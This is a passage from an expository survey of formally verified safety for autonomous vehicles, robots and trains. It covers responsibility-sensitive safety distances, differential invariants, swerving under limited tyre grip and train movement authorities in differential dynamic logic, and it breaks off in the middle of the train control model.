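*Safety enforcement for autonomous driving on a simulated highway using Asmeta models@run.time*, by Bombarda, Bonfanti and colleagues at the University of Bergamo, addresses the same task with a program that monitors a driving agent and brakes when the gap becomes too small. The safe distance comes from responsibility-sensitive safety, a set of driving rules that the task description suggests. Its formula is the last row of the table with a = A, solved for the gap. The group also tried a more cautious rule that assumes the ego vehicle is at top speed and the car ahead is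 standing still. With our values and a top speed of 36 m/s, this rule requires 132 metres between the bumpers, while the finer test requires 39. They point out that the simulator reports other vehicles only up to 200 metres away, which can be less than the safe distance. At 40 m/s with b = 4, the stopping distance alone is 200 metres, so a car with that detection range should not drive that fast.

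### Being followed

When the other car is behind, it may accelerate at A towards the ego vehicle, and its driver has no duty to brake. The ego vehicle can only keep its distance by speeding up. Prebet and colleagues view the road from a car that drives at exactly the speed limit V, which turns this into the problem they have already solved.

From there, every slower car seems to roll backwards. A car at 30 m/s seems to reverse at 6 m/s if V is 36. When it accelerates to 36 it seems to brake to a standstill, and afterwards it cannot go any faster. In this backward motion the ego vehicle comes second, because the other car is further back on the road. The ego vehicle is therefore the follower again. Its guaranteed acceleration G plays the part of the guaranteed braking b, and the other car's greatest acceleration A plays the part of B. The condition for the fallback becomes:

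```
y − (V − w)²/(2A) + L  <  x − (V − v)²/(2G)
```

For example, suppose V is 36 m/s and the ego vehicle drives at 30 m/s with G = 1.5 m/s². The car behind drives at 33 m/s and can accelerate at 3 m/s². While accelerating to the speed limit, the ego vehicle loses 36/3 = 12 metres to the imagined observer, and the car behind loses 9/6 = 1.5 metres. The positions must differ by more than 12 − 1.5 + 5 = 15.5 metres. If the ego vehicle first holds 30 m/s for another half second, it needs 3 metres more.

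The speed limit is essential because without one, a car behind that accelerates at 3 would eventually catch an ego vehicle that can guarantee an acceleration of only 1.5, however large the gap between them. The theorem does not cover a car behind that breaks the speed limit.

The result consists of two formulas, one for each order of the cars. For driving behind it reads:

```
limits on the parameters and speeds  ∧  x + L ≤ y  ∧  x + v²/(2b) + L < y + w²/(2B)
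      →  [model] x + L ≤ y
```

The formula for driving ahead has the same shape, but it exchanges the roles of the cars and starts from the condition for being followed. Both formulas require the ego vehicle's controller to run before any time passes. Cars in a single lane cannot pass each other, so Prebet and colleagues could prove the formulas separately. KeYmaera X checked both proofs. The researchers then used the test for driving behind to look for errors in neural networks that drive the ego vehicle.

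Neither formula covers a car with one neighbour close ahead and another close behind. The fallback would have to brake for the car ahead and accelerate for the car behind. The 2011 model avoids this conflict by making every car responsible for the distance to the car in front, which requires every car in the lane to follow the verified rule. The 2025 model lets the other car drive freely, but covers only one other car at a time.

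### Checking a given design

Manufacturers already have cruise controllers, and few would replace them with a nondeterministic program from a proof. *Using Theorem Provers to Guarantee Closed-Loop System Properties* (Aréchiga, Loos and colleagues, 2012) shows how they can use the two-car theorem to verify the controllers they have. The theorem covers every controller that brakes at b or harder whenever the distance test fails, so checking this one condition on a controller's outputs is enough to show that it is safe, without analyzing any differential equations.

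They tried it on a standard type of controller that computes the acceleration as a weighted sum of the error in the gap, the difference between the speeds and the error accumulated so far. The result is kept between −B and A. KeYmaera had to prove that, for the given weights and range of speeds, the sum is never above −b when the distance test fails. This took 46 user interactions, compared with 656 for the two-car proof. The same check can also take the weights and return a target gap that makes the controller safe.

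The same method handles sensor delay. Aréchiga and colleagues first bound how much the true positions and speeds can have changed since the sensors took readings d seconds ago. They then prove that if the old readings pass a stricter test, the current values pass the original one, so the proof about motion does not need to change.

The second example is an assistant for left turns across oncoming traffic. A car waits at the junction and needs to cover q metres to clear it. The assistant assumes that the oncoming car could approach at the top speed vmax and that the turning car accelerates at a rate of at least a. The turning car may go only if the oncoming car needs longer than √(2q/a) seconds to arrive, and once inside the junction it must keep going. With q = 20 metres, a = 2 m/s² and vmax = 20 m/s, the turn takes about 4.5 seconds, so the oncoming car must be at least 90 metres away. If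 the data about the oncoming car can be 0.3 seconds old, the assistant must add 6 metres to this distance.

*Stop and Go Adaptive Cruise Control* applies a similar method to a cruise control that also works in stop-and-go traffic. It starts from an abstract model that covers a class of safe solutions and uses KeYmaera to show that a more detailed design refines it, meaning that the design does only what the abstract model allows.

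## Responsibility-sensitive safety as a provable rule

Every theorem about safely following another car assumes limits on what the other driver may do, and someone has to decide which limits are fair. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) proposed such limits in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, calling their approach responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS). The three worked at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving technology, and they started from the legal duty of reasonable care. They observed that no car can be guaranteed never to be in an accident, since a car surrounded by others on a motorway can do nothing if they close in on it. They therefore chose a weaker guarantee, that a self-driving car never causes an accident and compensates for the reasonable mistakes of others.

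RSS turns five common-sense rules into formulas. Drivers must not run into the car ahead, cut in recklessly or insist on their right of way. They must also take care where visibility is limited and avoid any accident they can without causing another.

### The following distance again

The rule about the car ahead uses four figures, all of which have appeared before:

| In RSS | Here |
|---|---|
| Response time ρ | T |
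| Greatest acceleration of the car behind | A |
| Least braking of the car behind when it responds | b |
| Greatest braking of the car in front | B |

If the car behind drives at v and the car in front at w, the gap must be at least

```
v·T + A·T²/2 + (v + A·T)²/(2b) − w²/(2B)
```

or zero, if the formula gives a negative number. Once multiplied out, the formula is the adaptive cruise control test that Loos and colleagues published in 2011, solved for the gap. The previous section's example (30 m/s, A = 2, b = 6, B = 8, T = 0.5) again gives 39 metres between the bumpers.

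The new part of RSS specifies what each car must do when the gap becomes too small. For the first T seconds, the car behind may do anything except accelerate harder than A. After that, it must brake at b or harder until the gap is safe again. The car in front only has to avoid braking harder than B. It has no duty to speed up when another car comes too close behind.

Under RSS, each car ahead sets an upper limit on acceleration, and the controller obeys the lowest limit. This avoids the conflict between braking and accelerating that limited the highway model of Prebet and colleagues. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that with even a mild duty to accelerate away from a tailgater, the controller would have to consider all its neighbours together.

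Responsibility-sensitive safety defines a safe sideways distance in the same way. Two cars can collide only if they are too close both lengthwise and sideways, and the required response depends on which distance became unsafe last. In a queue of cars, it is the lengthwise distance, so the car behind must brake. Two cars side by side are already too close lengthwise. If one drifts towards the other, the sideways distance becomes unsafe last, and neither car may keep moving towards the other. The car that stayed in its lane already meets this requirement. If the drifting car keeps coming, the fifth rule applies, and the other car must brake or move aside if it can do so without breaking its duties towards anyone else.

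### A lemma and an assumption

In *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, Hasuo (2022) put these ideas in a form suited to proofs by defining an RSS rule as a condition paired with a response. The condition may refer only to current values, such as positions and speeds, so that a car can check it immediately. The response is a control strategy that usually ends with the car stopped. If the condition is true when the response begins, the response must not lead to a collision.

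Haydon, Bondu and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving*, then split the claim "there will be no collision" into two parts:

- **Conditional safety lemma:** if all vehicles comply with the rules, there is no collision.
- **Rule compliance assumption:** all vehicles do comply.

Mathematicians prove only the lemma. In dL, the program itself includes, as a test, the assumption that the other car's acceleration stays between −B and A.

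The lemma does not depend on how a vehicle's software works, so it applies to cars with very complicated software. Hasuo concedes that it is hard to prove that such software complies. He recommends adding a separate, small decision module that lets the complex controller drive while the condition holds and starts the response just before the condition would fail. The proof then needs to cover only the module, the response and the physics.

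Each rule covers one kind of traffic situation, and there are many kinds. Haydon and colleagues cite a test in the driving simulator CARLA in which an autopilot drove dangerously at a junction even though a software library of RSS rules was guarding it. They attribute this to the library essentially using the following-distance rule, which was not designed for junctions.

### The proof in KeYmaera X

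The 2017 proofs were done on paper. In *Slow Down, Move Over*, Strauss and Mitsch (2023) wrote the lengthwise rules in dL and proved them in KeYmaera X. In their model, both cars can choose any acceleration within their limits while the gap is safe, and otherwise the prescribed response takes over. For cars driving in the same direction, the loop invariant compares the two stopping points, as in the cruise control proof. Quantifier elimination could in principle have finished the arithmetic by itself but would have taken too long, so they supplied intermediate facts, for example that a gap large enough for a response time of T is large enough for any shorter time.

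They also proved the rule for two cars that approach each other in one lane, as on a narrow road. Both cars have to brake, and the invariant is that the first car's stopping point lies before the second's. They treated the two situations separately because a car must stop and change gear before it can reverse. A car can change its sideways direction without stopping, and they left the sideways rules for future work.

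A safe distance could still be needlessly long. To show that this one is not, Strauss and Mitsch used a diamond formula:

```
gap = required distance − ε   →   ⟨worst case for T seconds; (response)*⟩ collision
```

They proved it for every positive ε and for both driving directions. If the car behind starts even a centimetre too close, accelerates for its full response time and then brakes only at b, while the car in front brakes at B, the cars collide.

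The distance is therefore optimal for a driver who uses every freedom the rule grants. Another driver may be able to follow more closely. In the example above, the rule requires 39 metres, but a car that immediately brakes at 6 m/s² needs less than 19 metres.

The proved model leaves many choices open, and an executable program has to settle them. Strauss and Mitsch list four: whether to drive freely or respond when the gap is exactly at the limit, which acceleration to choose, how long each cycle lasts and how many cycles to run. They wrote a driving rule with fixed choices, in which the car behind always accelerates at A and the car in front always brakes at B, and proved that it refines the free-driving part of the model. A translator turns such programs into Python. Strauss and Mitsch proved that the Python program reaches only states that the original program can reach, provided that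 Python's numbers behave like exact real numbers. Real computers round numbers, and they suggest handling this with interval arithmetic, which calculates with upper and lower bounds.

They simulated the result with a runtime monitor, which checks during the run that the cars' behaviour still fits the proved model. In one test they gave the rear car a faulty controller that kept accelerating for one step after it should have begun to brake. The monitor raised an alarm at that step, and the cars then collided. Braking at the alarm would have prevented the collision. In another test, two cars approached each other, and raising the response time from 1 to 6 left a much larger final gap between them. These tests illustrate the method on chosen cases, and the simulated cars move exactly as the model assumes.

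### Getting somewhere safely

The original rules prevent collisions but do not help a car reach its destination. This matters when a self-driving car leaves the conditions it was built for and has to stop on the hard shoulder. Braking in its lane would satisfy the following-distance rule but leave the car stopped in traffic.

Hasuo, Eberhart and colleagues (2022), in *Goal-Aware RSS for Complex Scenarios via Program Logic*, therefore extended RSS to rules that guarantee a goal as well as safety. Their logic, dFHL, adds differential equations to Floyd–Hoare logic, a classic method for proving programs correct. Its statements have four parts:

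```
{condition}  manoeuvre  {goal} : safety
```

This means that if the manoeuvre starts when the condition is true, it ends with the goal true, and the safety property holds throughout. In dL, the car's arrival would need a separate diamond formula.

Two statements of this form can be combined into a proof of a longer manoeuvre if the first manoeuvre ends in a state from which the second can safely start. *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (2024) describes how this works when a car in the first lane has to cross the second and stop at a given point on the shoulder. The derivation works backwards from the last part of the manoeuvre, stopping at the point, and gives the condition from which this succeeds. That condition becomes the goal of the part before it, changing to the shoulder, and so on back to the start. The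 result is one condition on the present positions and speeds, together with the times for which the car should accelerate, cruise or brake.

The pull-over rule makes a strong assumption about the other drivers: it guarantees arrival only if all the other cars hold their speeds, whereas the following-distance rule lets them brake at up to B. Eberhart, Dubut and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving*, addressed this by layering three controllers. An ordinary planner drives for as long as the pull-over rule's condition holds with some margin. Then the proved pull-over manoeuvre takes over, and if another car changes speed, the car falls back on ordinary RSS braking. Control returns to the higher layers once traffic permits. Two controllers could in principle hand over to each other for ever, so the paper also gives versions that limit the number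 of switches or the time spent switching.

They proved two guarantees. If the other vehicles hold their speeds, the car stops at its target and keeps its distances on the way. If the other vehicles change speed but do not run into the car from behind, the car may miss its target but still avoids collisions.

The simulations used a research planner from Mazda and varied the target, the starting positions and speeds, and the moments at which other cars braked. No run ended in a collision, and the controlled car reached the shoulder in every setting in which nobody braked. In the two braking runs described in detail, it started at 14 m/s among others at 10 m/s, aiming to accelerate and merge in front of a car in the next lane. Then a car further ahead braked at 3 m/s². When that car braked for half a second, the controlled car still merged as planned. When the braking lasted two seconds and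 the target was nearer, it merged behind its neighbour instead. It reached the target both times, but two selected runs do not show how often it would do so when other cars brake.

### Letting an algorithm find the condition

Junctions are harder because either car may arrive first, and each reacts to the other. Haydon and colleagues studied a car that turns right across an oncoming lane, as in countries that drive on the left. In their study, the car responds by stopping as quickly as possible, which is not always safe. At 10 m/s, with a response time of 0.3 seconds and braking at 5 m/s², the car needs 13 metres to stop. If the oncoming lane begins 11 metres ahead, the car stops in the path of the oncoming car, and avoiding a collision depends on whether the other driver can stop too.

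Three small diagrams describe each vehicle, one each for its position, speed and reaction timer. The position diagram, for example, has the stages "before", "in" and "after" the zone where the lanes cross. A program combines the six diagrams into one that contains every possible order of events. The oncoming car may accelerate, cruise or brake until it sees the turning car in the zone, and must then brake after its response time. The model covers all these choices by tracking only the fastest and slowest possible oncoming cars.

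The algorithm works backwards from the end. It marks every stage in which both cars are in the zone as forbidden, and every stage in which one car has left or both have stopped as safe. For each earlier stage, it computes the positions and speeds from which the motion leads only to acceptable stages. The result for the first stage is the condition of the RSS rule. The computation took a couple of minutes, with a few simple hints from the user, such as that speeds are not negative.

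To measure how cautious the condition is, Haydon and colleagues simulated 2,916 starting situations, with each car between 5 and 45 metres from the centre of the zone and driving at 3 to 18 m/s. They ran each situation eight times, varying the oncoming car's acceleration from −5 to 2 m/s², for 23,328 simulations in total.

| | Condition true | Condition false |
|---|---|---|
| A collision in at least one of eight runs | 0 | 558 |
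| No collision in any run | 2,296 | 62 |

The proof guarantees the zero because the simulated drivers obey the rules it assumes, so the result mainly confirms that the software is right. The 62 false alarms are one tenth of all alarms and fewer than 3% of the situations without a collision. The true share may be lower, because each simulated driver kept one acceleration until it had to brake, and a driver who changed it midway might have crashed in some of the 62. However, the condition covers only braking. A car that fails it might avoid a collision by accelerating out of the junction, which would need a separate condition.

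### If others do not keep to the rules

The main objection to RSS is that its guarantee depends on how other people behave. An oncoming driver who looks at a phone instead of braking can hit the turning car even if the RSS condition was satisfied.

Haydon and colleagues reply that the assumption is realistic. Safety modules can enforce the rules on automated vehicles, and law and custom already enforce the rules for everyone else, which are mild, such as not jumping onto a motorway. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that a driver who had to allow for everything others could physically do would be unable to drive. Hasuo accepts that accidents will continue because human drivers break rules, but he still sees RSS as useful because it identifies who was at fault.

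These replies justify having some assumption, but neither they nor the proof can show how often real drivers break it. The fifth rule slightly reduces the dependence on that assumption. However, it requires evasive action only if a suitable manoeuvre exists, and the car plans that manoeuvre by predicting that the offender will carry on as before.

The braking figures are a related difficulty because the required gap is very sensitive to them. Hasuo quotes example values of T = 0.3 s, A = 2, b = 4 and B = 8 m/s². The table starts from these and varies the braking figures, with both cars at 30 m/s.

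| b | B | Required gap | Time gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 70 m | 2.3 s |
| 4 m/s² | 10 m/s² | 81 m | 2.7 s |
| 4 m/s² | no limit | 126 m | 4.2 s |
| 7 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 20 m | 0.7 s |

Suppose a car follows at 70 metres and the car ahead brakes at 10 m/s² instead of the 8 m/s² the rule assumed. If the follower accelerates for its full response time and then brakes at 4 m/s², it crashes at about 9.5 m/s (34 km/h). If it brakes at 5 m/s², it stops with 12 metres to spare. A cautious b therefore covers some errors in B, but the last row leaves little margin for them.

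Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that with no limit on B, a car would have to treat every vehicle ahead as if it were standing still, and traffic could not flow. They conclude that regulators should set the figures, with different values for wet or icy roads and perhaps a higher b for automated cars, which brake better than most people. The safety of the rule on a real road then depends partly on a public decision about acceptable risk, because a car with unusually good brakes can still brake harder than the B the regulator chose.

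Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021), in *Algorithmic Ethics*, object to the content of the rules. They translated part of RSS into a deontic logic, which is used to reason about what somebody ought to do, including after a duty has been broken. From this translation they derived that RSS allows a car to facilitate an accident, and concluded that the rules need refining. The safety lemma does not exclude this, because it concerns only traffic in which everyone complies.

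## Steering round obstacles

Every theorem so far concerns motion along a line, but a car that steers moves on a curve. If the car drives at constant speed v on a circle of radius r, then after t seconds it has moved r·sin(v·t/r) metres forward and r·(1 − cos(v·t/r)) metres to the side. Quantifier elimination decides only formulas built from addition and multiplication, so it cannot finish a proof that substitutes these expressions for the car's position.

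### Proving without solving

The condition J for following another car was a simple differential invariant, and the same idea works on curves. As Platzer explains in *The Structure of Differential Invariants and Differential Cut Elimination* (2011), a system that starts inside a region stays there if its motion never points out of it. For a region described by an inequality e ≥ 0, the rule is:

```
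to prove:   e ≥ 0  →  [x′ = f(x) & Q] e ≥ 0
show:       Q  →  (e)′ ≥ 0,   with f(x) in place of x′
```

Here (e)′ is the rate of change of e, computed by the usual rules of differentiation. If e starts at zero or above and never falls, it stays at zero or above. For an equation e = 0, the rate must be zero. The second line contains no differential equation, so quantifier elimination can decide it.

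Take a vehicle on a circular arc. It is at (x, y), its heading is the vector (c, s), and it turns at the rate ω = v/r. Mathematically c and s are the cosine and sine of the heading angle, but the model treats them as ordinary variables with their own equations:

```
{x′ = v·c, y′ = v·s, c′ = −ω·s, s′ = ω·c, v′ = a, ω′ = a/r, t′ = 1
   & v ≥ 0 ∧ t ≤ T}
```

The goal is to show that the vehicle's displacement along the x axis never exceeds the distance it has travelled. Both t and the travelled distance start at zero, and the distance after t seconds is t·(v − a·t/2), where v is the current speed. Write x₀ for the starting position. The claim is x − x₀ ≤ t·(v − a·t/2), and the rule asks for the rates of both sides:

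```
left:    (x − x₀)′            =  v·c
right:   (v·t − a·t²/2)′      =  a·t + v − a·t  =  v
```

So the proof needs v·c ≤ v. Because v is not negative, this holds if c ≤ 1, but nothing in the domain excludes a state with c = 2. The proof first has to establish that the heading always has length 1, which takes one line:

```
(c² + s²)′  =  2c·(−ω·s) + 2s·(ω·c)  =  0
```

If c² + s² = 1 at the start, it therefore remains true, and the next step adds it to the domain alongside v ≥ 0. Then c ≤ 1, so v·c ≤ v, which proves the claim about x. The same calculation gives the lower limit for x and both limits for y. Since the axes can point anywhere, it bounds the displacement in every direction. A vehicle that brakes from 10 m/s at 4 m/s² for one second travels 8 metres, so whatever curve it takes, it ends up in a square that extends 8 metres to each side of its starting point.

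A differential cut adds a proved invariant to the domain. This adds no assumption about the vehicle, because the proof has shown that the motion never leaves the smaller domain. Once the domain contains enough facts to imply safety, the proof can drop the differential equation. *A Complete Uniform Substitution Calculus for Differential Dynamic Logic* (2016) gives an axiom for this last step, called differential weakening.

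A cut resembles a lemma in ordinary logic. Lemmas save work but aren't necessary, whereas some true statements about differential equations can be proved by differential invariants only with cuts. Platzer proved this, refuting his own earlier conjecture that cuts were also unnecessary.

### What a robot owes to moving obstacles

*Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) applies this kind of proof to robots that drive forwards along arcs. It starts from the dynamic window algorithm, a standard method that considers many combinations of speed and curve and keeps those that let the robot stop before the nearest obstacle. In the paper's model, the robot may always brake on its current curve, but it may accelerate or choose a new curve only if a distance test passes. The obstacle's position is arbitrary for each test, so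 the proof covers every obstacle, including the nearest.

With moving obstacles, safety needs a definition first, since somebody can always walk into a parked robot. Mitsch and colleagues prove four versions:

- **Static safety:** the robot never hits an obstacle. Obstacles must never move.
- **Passive safety:** the robot is never moving at the moment of a collision. Obstacles may move in any direction, but no faster than V.
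- **Passive friendly safety:** in addition, the robot stops only where others still have room to stop. Obstacles must be able to brake at bₒ or harder after a reaction time of at most τ.
- **Passive orientation safety:** the robot answers only for what it can see, and always stops inside its field of view. Obstacles outside that view must keep clear of the robot.

The distances build on each other. Let S be the stop-line distance, v²/(2b) + (A/b + 1)·(A·T²/2 + T·v), and let R = T + (v + A·T)/b be the longest time before the robot has stopped. The last column gives the distances for a robot moving at 2 m/s with A = 1, b = 2 and T = 0.1, among people who walk at up to 1.5 m/s, react within half a second and slow down at 1.5 m/s² or more.

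| Notion | Distance needed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Static | S | 1.3 m |
| Passive | S + V·R | 3.0 m |
| Passive friendly | S + V·R + τ·V + V²/(2bₒ) | 4.5 m |
| Passive orientation | S + V·R to visible obstacles, and S < γ·r | 3.0 m |

In the last row, γ is the angular width of the field of view in radians, and r is the radius of the curve. After exactly γ·r metres of arc, a turning robot leaves the area it could see when it chose the curve. With a 120-degree field of view, the example robot may not choose a curve with a radius below 0.62 metres. The test does not limit sensor range, so a real robot needs one more condition.

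Stating passive friendly safety requires a diamond modality inside a box modality, because however the robot has driven, the obstacle must still have some way to stop without a collision. Passive safety is weaker, and a robot that stops right in front of a cyclist satisfies it.

Mitsch and colleagues also solve the formulas for the robot's maximum speed. With A, b and V equal to 1 and T = 0.05, a robot 1.25 metres from the nearest obstacle may drive at 1.48 m/s if obstacles stand still and at 0.77 m/s if they can move. At 0.25 metres, as in a doorway, the limits are 0.61 and 0.12 m/s respectively. Their list of minimum distances for passive safety seems to contain a copying error, because it repeats the figures for stationary obstacles. For a robot at 1 m/s with the same parameters, the list gives 0.61 metres, while the proved formula gives 1.70 metres.

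Passive safety suits slow robots in open spaces but would be impractical on a motorway. A car at 30 m/s with A = 2, b = 8 and T = 0.5 would have to stay 207 metres from every other car if the others may also do 30 m/s. V bounds the other cars' speed but not their direction, so the same distance applies to a car driving normally in the next lane. Only passive orientation safety, which Mitsch and colleagues recommend for places with a clear structure such as lanes, uses the fact that traffic keeps to its side.

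The basic test is also weak because it ignores steering. It compares the obstacle's distance along the x or y axis with the distance the robot could cover, as though the robot might head straight for the obstacle. Mitsch and colleagues give the example of a robot driving at 4 m/s round a circle with a circumference of 2 metres. In a reaction time of one second, the robot goes round twice and never gets further than 0.64 metres from its starting point, but the test counts this as 4 metres of possible approach.

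They therefore proved a second test, which requires the distance between the obstacle and the circle on which the robot drives to exceed the distance the obstacle can cover before the robot stops. For a stationary obstacle, it is enough that the circle misses it. The robot may use whichever test passes, so it can drive round a pillar that the first test would have made it stop for. Since the model treats the robot as a point, engineers have to enlarge each obstacle by the robot's shape.

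KeYmaera checked these theorems and automated 85% of the proof steps, but Mitsch and colleagues supplied the loop and differential invariants themselves. Further versions cover obstacles that can change course at any moment, and errors in measurement and in the brakes.

### Sharing the grip between brakes and steering

The robot model limits braking and turning separately. On a road both depend on the same tyres, and a car that is already braking as hard as it can has no grip left for turning. Abhishek, Sood and Jeannin, at the University of Michigan, built this limit into a dL model (Abhishek, Sood and Jeannin, 2020, *Formal Verification of Braking while Swerving in Automobiles*). If μ is the coefficient of friction and g is gravity, the tyres can change the car's velocity by at most μ·g per second. A deceleration p and a sideways acceleration q at the limit of grip satisfy

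```
p² + q²  =  (μ·g)²
```

which is a circle. Because forces at right angles combine by their squares, sharing costs little. A car that uses 94% of its grip for turning still has 34% for braking.

The first proof covers swerving without any change of speed. The car drives round an arc with a radius R of at least v²/(μ·g), then continues straight on. The model treats the car as a rectangle and the obstacle as a fixed point. It describes the safe region in two ways. The first description states that the rectangle misses the obstacle at every position along the path. This is convenient for a proof, but the car's computer cannot use it because the path has infinitely many positions. The second is a list of inequalities in the obstacle's coordinates. KeYmaera X checked that the first description implies safety and that the two are equivalent. The model leaves out the part of the body behind the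 rear axle, which makes a difference of a few centimetres for an ordinary car and more for a bus.

When the car brakes while steering, its path is a logarithmic spiral, and the equations involve exponentials. As with the heading vector, Abhishek and colleagues added a variable for the exponential and described it only by its rate of change. They then had to add four facts with differential cuts, including that the heading has length 1, before they could prove that the spiral is invariant.

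This second result is much weaker. The model treats the car as a point that follows the spiral until it stops. This makes the car turn ever faster, which Abhishek and colleagues concede is unrealistic. In x and y coordinates, KeYmaera X checked the safety theorem, but Abhishek and colleagues proved only by hand that the test a car could evaluate matches the safe region. In polar coordinates centred on the end of the spiral, KeYmaera X checked both the theorem and the match. But the car's software would still have to compute the obstacle's polar coordinates, which involve exponentials, and the proof doesn't cover that computation.

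The circle also shows when swerving beats braking. Full braking takes v²/(2μ·g) metres. A point car that swerves at constant speed has moved w metres sideways after √(2R·w − w²) metres forward, with R = v²/(μ·g). With μ = 0.7, the value Abhishek and colleagues use in a simulation, and w = 2 metres, about the width of a car, the distances are:

| Speed | Distance to stop | Distance to move 2 m sideways |
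|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 1.8 m | 3.3 m |
| 10 m/s | 7.3 m | 7.4 m |
| 15 m/s | 16.4 m | 11.3 m |
| 30 m/s | 65.6 m | 22.8 m |

Swerving needs less room than braking above about 10 m/s (36 km/h), because stopping distance grows with the square of the speed, while swerving distance grows only roughly in proportion to it. On a slippery road with μ = 0.2, this threshold drops to 5.4 m/s. Combining braking and swerving can need even less room. At 15 m/s, a car that uses 94% of its grip for turning and 34% for braking needs 11.1 metres, and it passes the obstacle at 13 m/s instead of 15.

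These figures overstate the advantage of swerving, because after the 11.3 metres the car points 20 degrees away from its lane. If it has to be parallel to the lane again when it reaches the obstacle, it needs 16.1 metres, only slightly less than it needs to stop. The space beside the obstacle must also be free, and the proofs cover just one stationary obstacle. In traffic, a swerve also affects the car behind, and *Universally Safe Swerve Manoeuvres for Autonomous Driving* (2020) considers how a following car has to brake or swerve when the car ahead does either.

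### Staying near a path and arriving

None of this guarantees that the vehicle reaches its goal, because an obstacle that moves freely can block every route. Mitsch and colleagues proved that their robot can cross an intersection, but only if the other vehicle never drives slower than some minimum speed. Otherwise, the other vehicle could stop in the intersection.

*A Formal Safety Net for Waypoint Following in Ground Robots* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2019) leaves obstacle avoidance to the planning software. The planner supplies a series of points, each with an arc that leads to it and a range of permitted speeds, and the theorem covers how the vehicle follows them. If the points are badly chosen, the vehicle can follow them perfectly and still collide.

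The model describes the road from the driver's seat. The vehicle stays at the origin, and the waypoint, x metres ahead and y metres to the left, moves towards it. With curvature k, which is one divided by the radius, the plant is:

```
{x′ = v·(k·y − 1), y′ = −v·k·x, v′ = a, t′ = 1 & t ≤ T ∧ v ≥ 0}
```

An arc of curvature k leads exactly to the waypoint if k·(x² + y²)/2 = y. For a point 20 metres ahead and 2 metres to the left, this gives a radius of 101 metres. A differential invariant shows that the vehicle then stays on course:

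```
(k·(x² + y²)/2 − y)′  =  k·x·v·(k·y − 1) − k·y·v·k·x + v·k·x  =  0
```

No real vehicle follows an arc exactly, so the model widens it to a strip with a margin ε:

```
|k|·ε ≤ 1  ∧  |k·(x² + y² − ε²)/2 − y| < ε
```

This differs from the exact condition only by constants, so the same calculation proves that the vehicle stays in the strip while k is fixed. Each new curvature the controller picks must also pass the test.

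The speed test resembles the one for the stop line. The vehicle may be too fast for the moment if it has enough room to slow down before the waypoint. To get below an upper limit h, it needs

```
(1 + |k|·ε)² · (v·T + a·T²/2 + ((v + a·T)² − h²)/(2b)) + ε  ≤  max(|x|, |y|)
```

The factor in front allows for the inner edge of the strip being shorter than the outer edge, and it is never more than 4. With b = 4, T = 0.1 and ε = 1, a vehicle on a straight road approaching a bend at 15 m/s, where the bend's limit is 10 m/s, must have 18.1 metres left to hold its speed for another cycle.

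Bohrer and colleagues proved two theorems in KeYmaera X. The first is that whenever the waypoint is within ε of the vehicle, the speed is in the permitted range. Its loop invariant includes the strip, so the vehicle also stays near its path. The second is that after any run, if the vehicle is still moving and has not passed the waypoint, some sequence of accelerations brings it there at a permitted speed. This theorem is a diamond formula, so it guarantees only that such a sequence exists. In the proof, the vehicle first brings its speed into the range and then holds it. From then on x² + y² falls at the rate 2v·x, so the vehicle gets closer to the waypoint until it arrives.

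The proofs took 279 user interactions for safety and 589 for arrival. KeYmaera X carried out about 54,000 and 226,000 steps itself.

They tested the model in AirSim, a driving simulator with its own, more detailed physics, and allowed a margin of one metre. No run violated safety. However, a check that the simulated motion fitted the model failed 4% of the time for the slowest of the three well-tuned controllers on a track with tight turns, and 66% of the time for all three on a fast track, where they averaged 29.5 m/s. The theorem therefore did not apply for most of the drive on the fast track, and safety there is only a test result. *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (Ishii, 2026) later adapted the model to the open-source driving platform Autoware.

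### Showing that a safe action exists

All these proofs begin with a controller or a test that somebody has already designed. Panja and Platzer (2026), in *Comparison Invariants for Verifying Control Invariance*, start earlier, with whether any safe action exists. Their rules concern a quantity h that must not become negative, for example the gap to the car ahead minus a required minimum. An ordinary differential invariant demands that h never falls. A comparison invariant lets it fall, but more slowly the closer it gets to zero. With the simplest choice, the controls must always permit

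```
h′  ≥  −λ·h      for some fixed λ > 0
```

Then h shrinks no faster than a decaying exponential, so it never goes below zero. Control barrier functions, which robotics engineers widely use to keep controllers safe, are a special case. Engineers often don't verify that the function they chose is valid, and the new rules let them prove this in dL.

Their vehicle example is a cruise control on a straight road behind a car at constant speed w. The controller sets its own speed u directly, so the condition becomes u ≤ w + λ·h. With w = 20 m/s, λ = 0.5 and a spare distance of h = 10 m, the car may drive at up to 25 m/s, and this limit falls towards 20 m/s as h shrinks to zero. Standing still always satisfies the condition. Loos and colleagues proved a stronger result in 2011, for cars that have limited brakes and follow a leader that may brake at any time.

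Comparison invariants have not yet extended what researchers can prove about vehicles. Panja and Platzer derive the new rules from dL's existing ones, so the rules can shorten proofs but cannot make new theorems provable. KeYmaera X does not include them yet, and the paper has no example in which a vehicle steers. They could help with steering, because a designer could check that a safe combination of steering and braking exists everywhere in a region before writing a controller to find it.

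## Trains and aircraft: proofs against real specifications

For most of the vehicles described so far, researchers designed the controller together with its proof. They have also applied dL to trains and airliners for which other engineers had already written the specification, the physical model or the software.

### Permission to move

The European Train Control System is a standard for keeping trains apart. At its level 3, a control centre called the radio block controller tells each train by radio how far it may go. This permission, called the movement authority, grows as the train ahead moves on. Platzer and Quesel (2009), in *European Train Control System*, modelled the standard in dL and proved a corrected version safe.

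If every train stays inside its authority and no two authorities overlap, trains cannot collide. A proof that one train stays inside its authority therefore applies to a line with any number of trains. The control centre still has to keep the authorities from overlapping, which requires the correct position of each train's rear. Platzer and Quesel left this out and concentrated on the trains' motion.

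An authority consists of an end point e, a speed d that the train must not exceed beyond e, and a recommended speed that it may briefly exceed. Behind a stationary train d is zero, and before a slow stretch of track it is positive. A train at position x with speed v is safe if x ≥ e implies v ≤ d. The model follows the official specification:

```
train   =  choose a;  if (e − x ≤ SB or emergency)  a := −b;  move for at most T seconds
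centre  =  emergency message  ∪  any new e, d and recommended speed
model   =  (train ∪ centre)*
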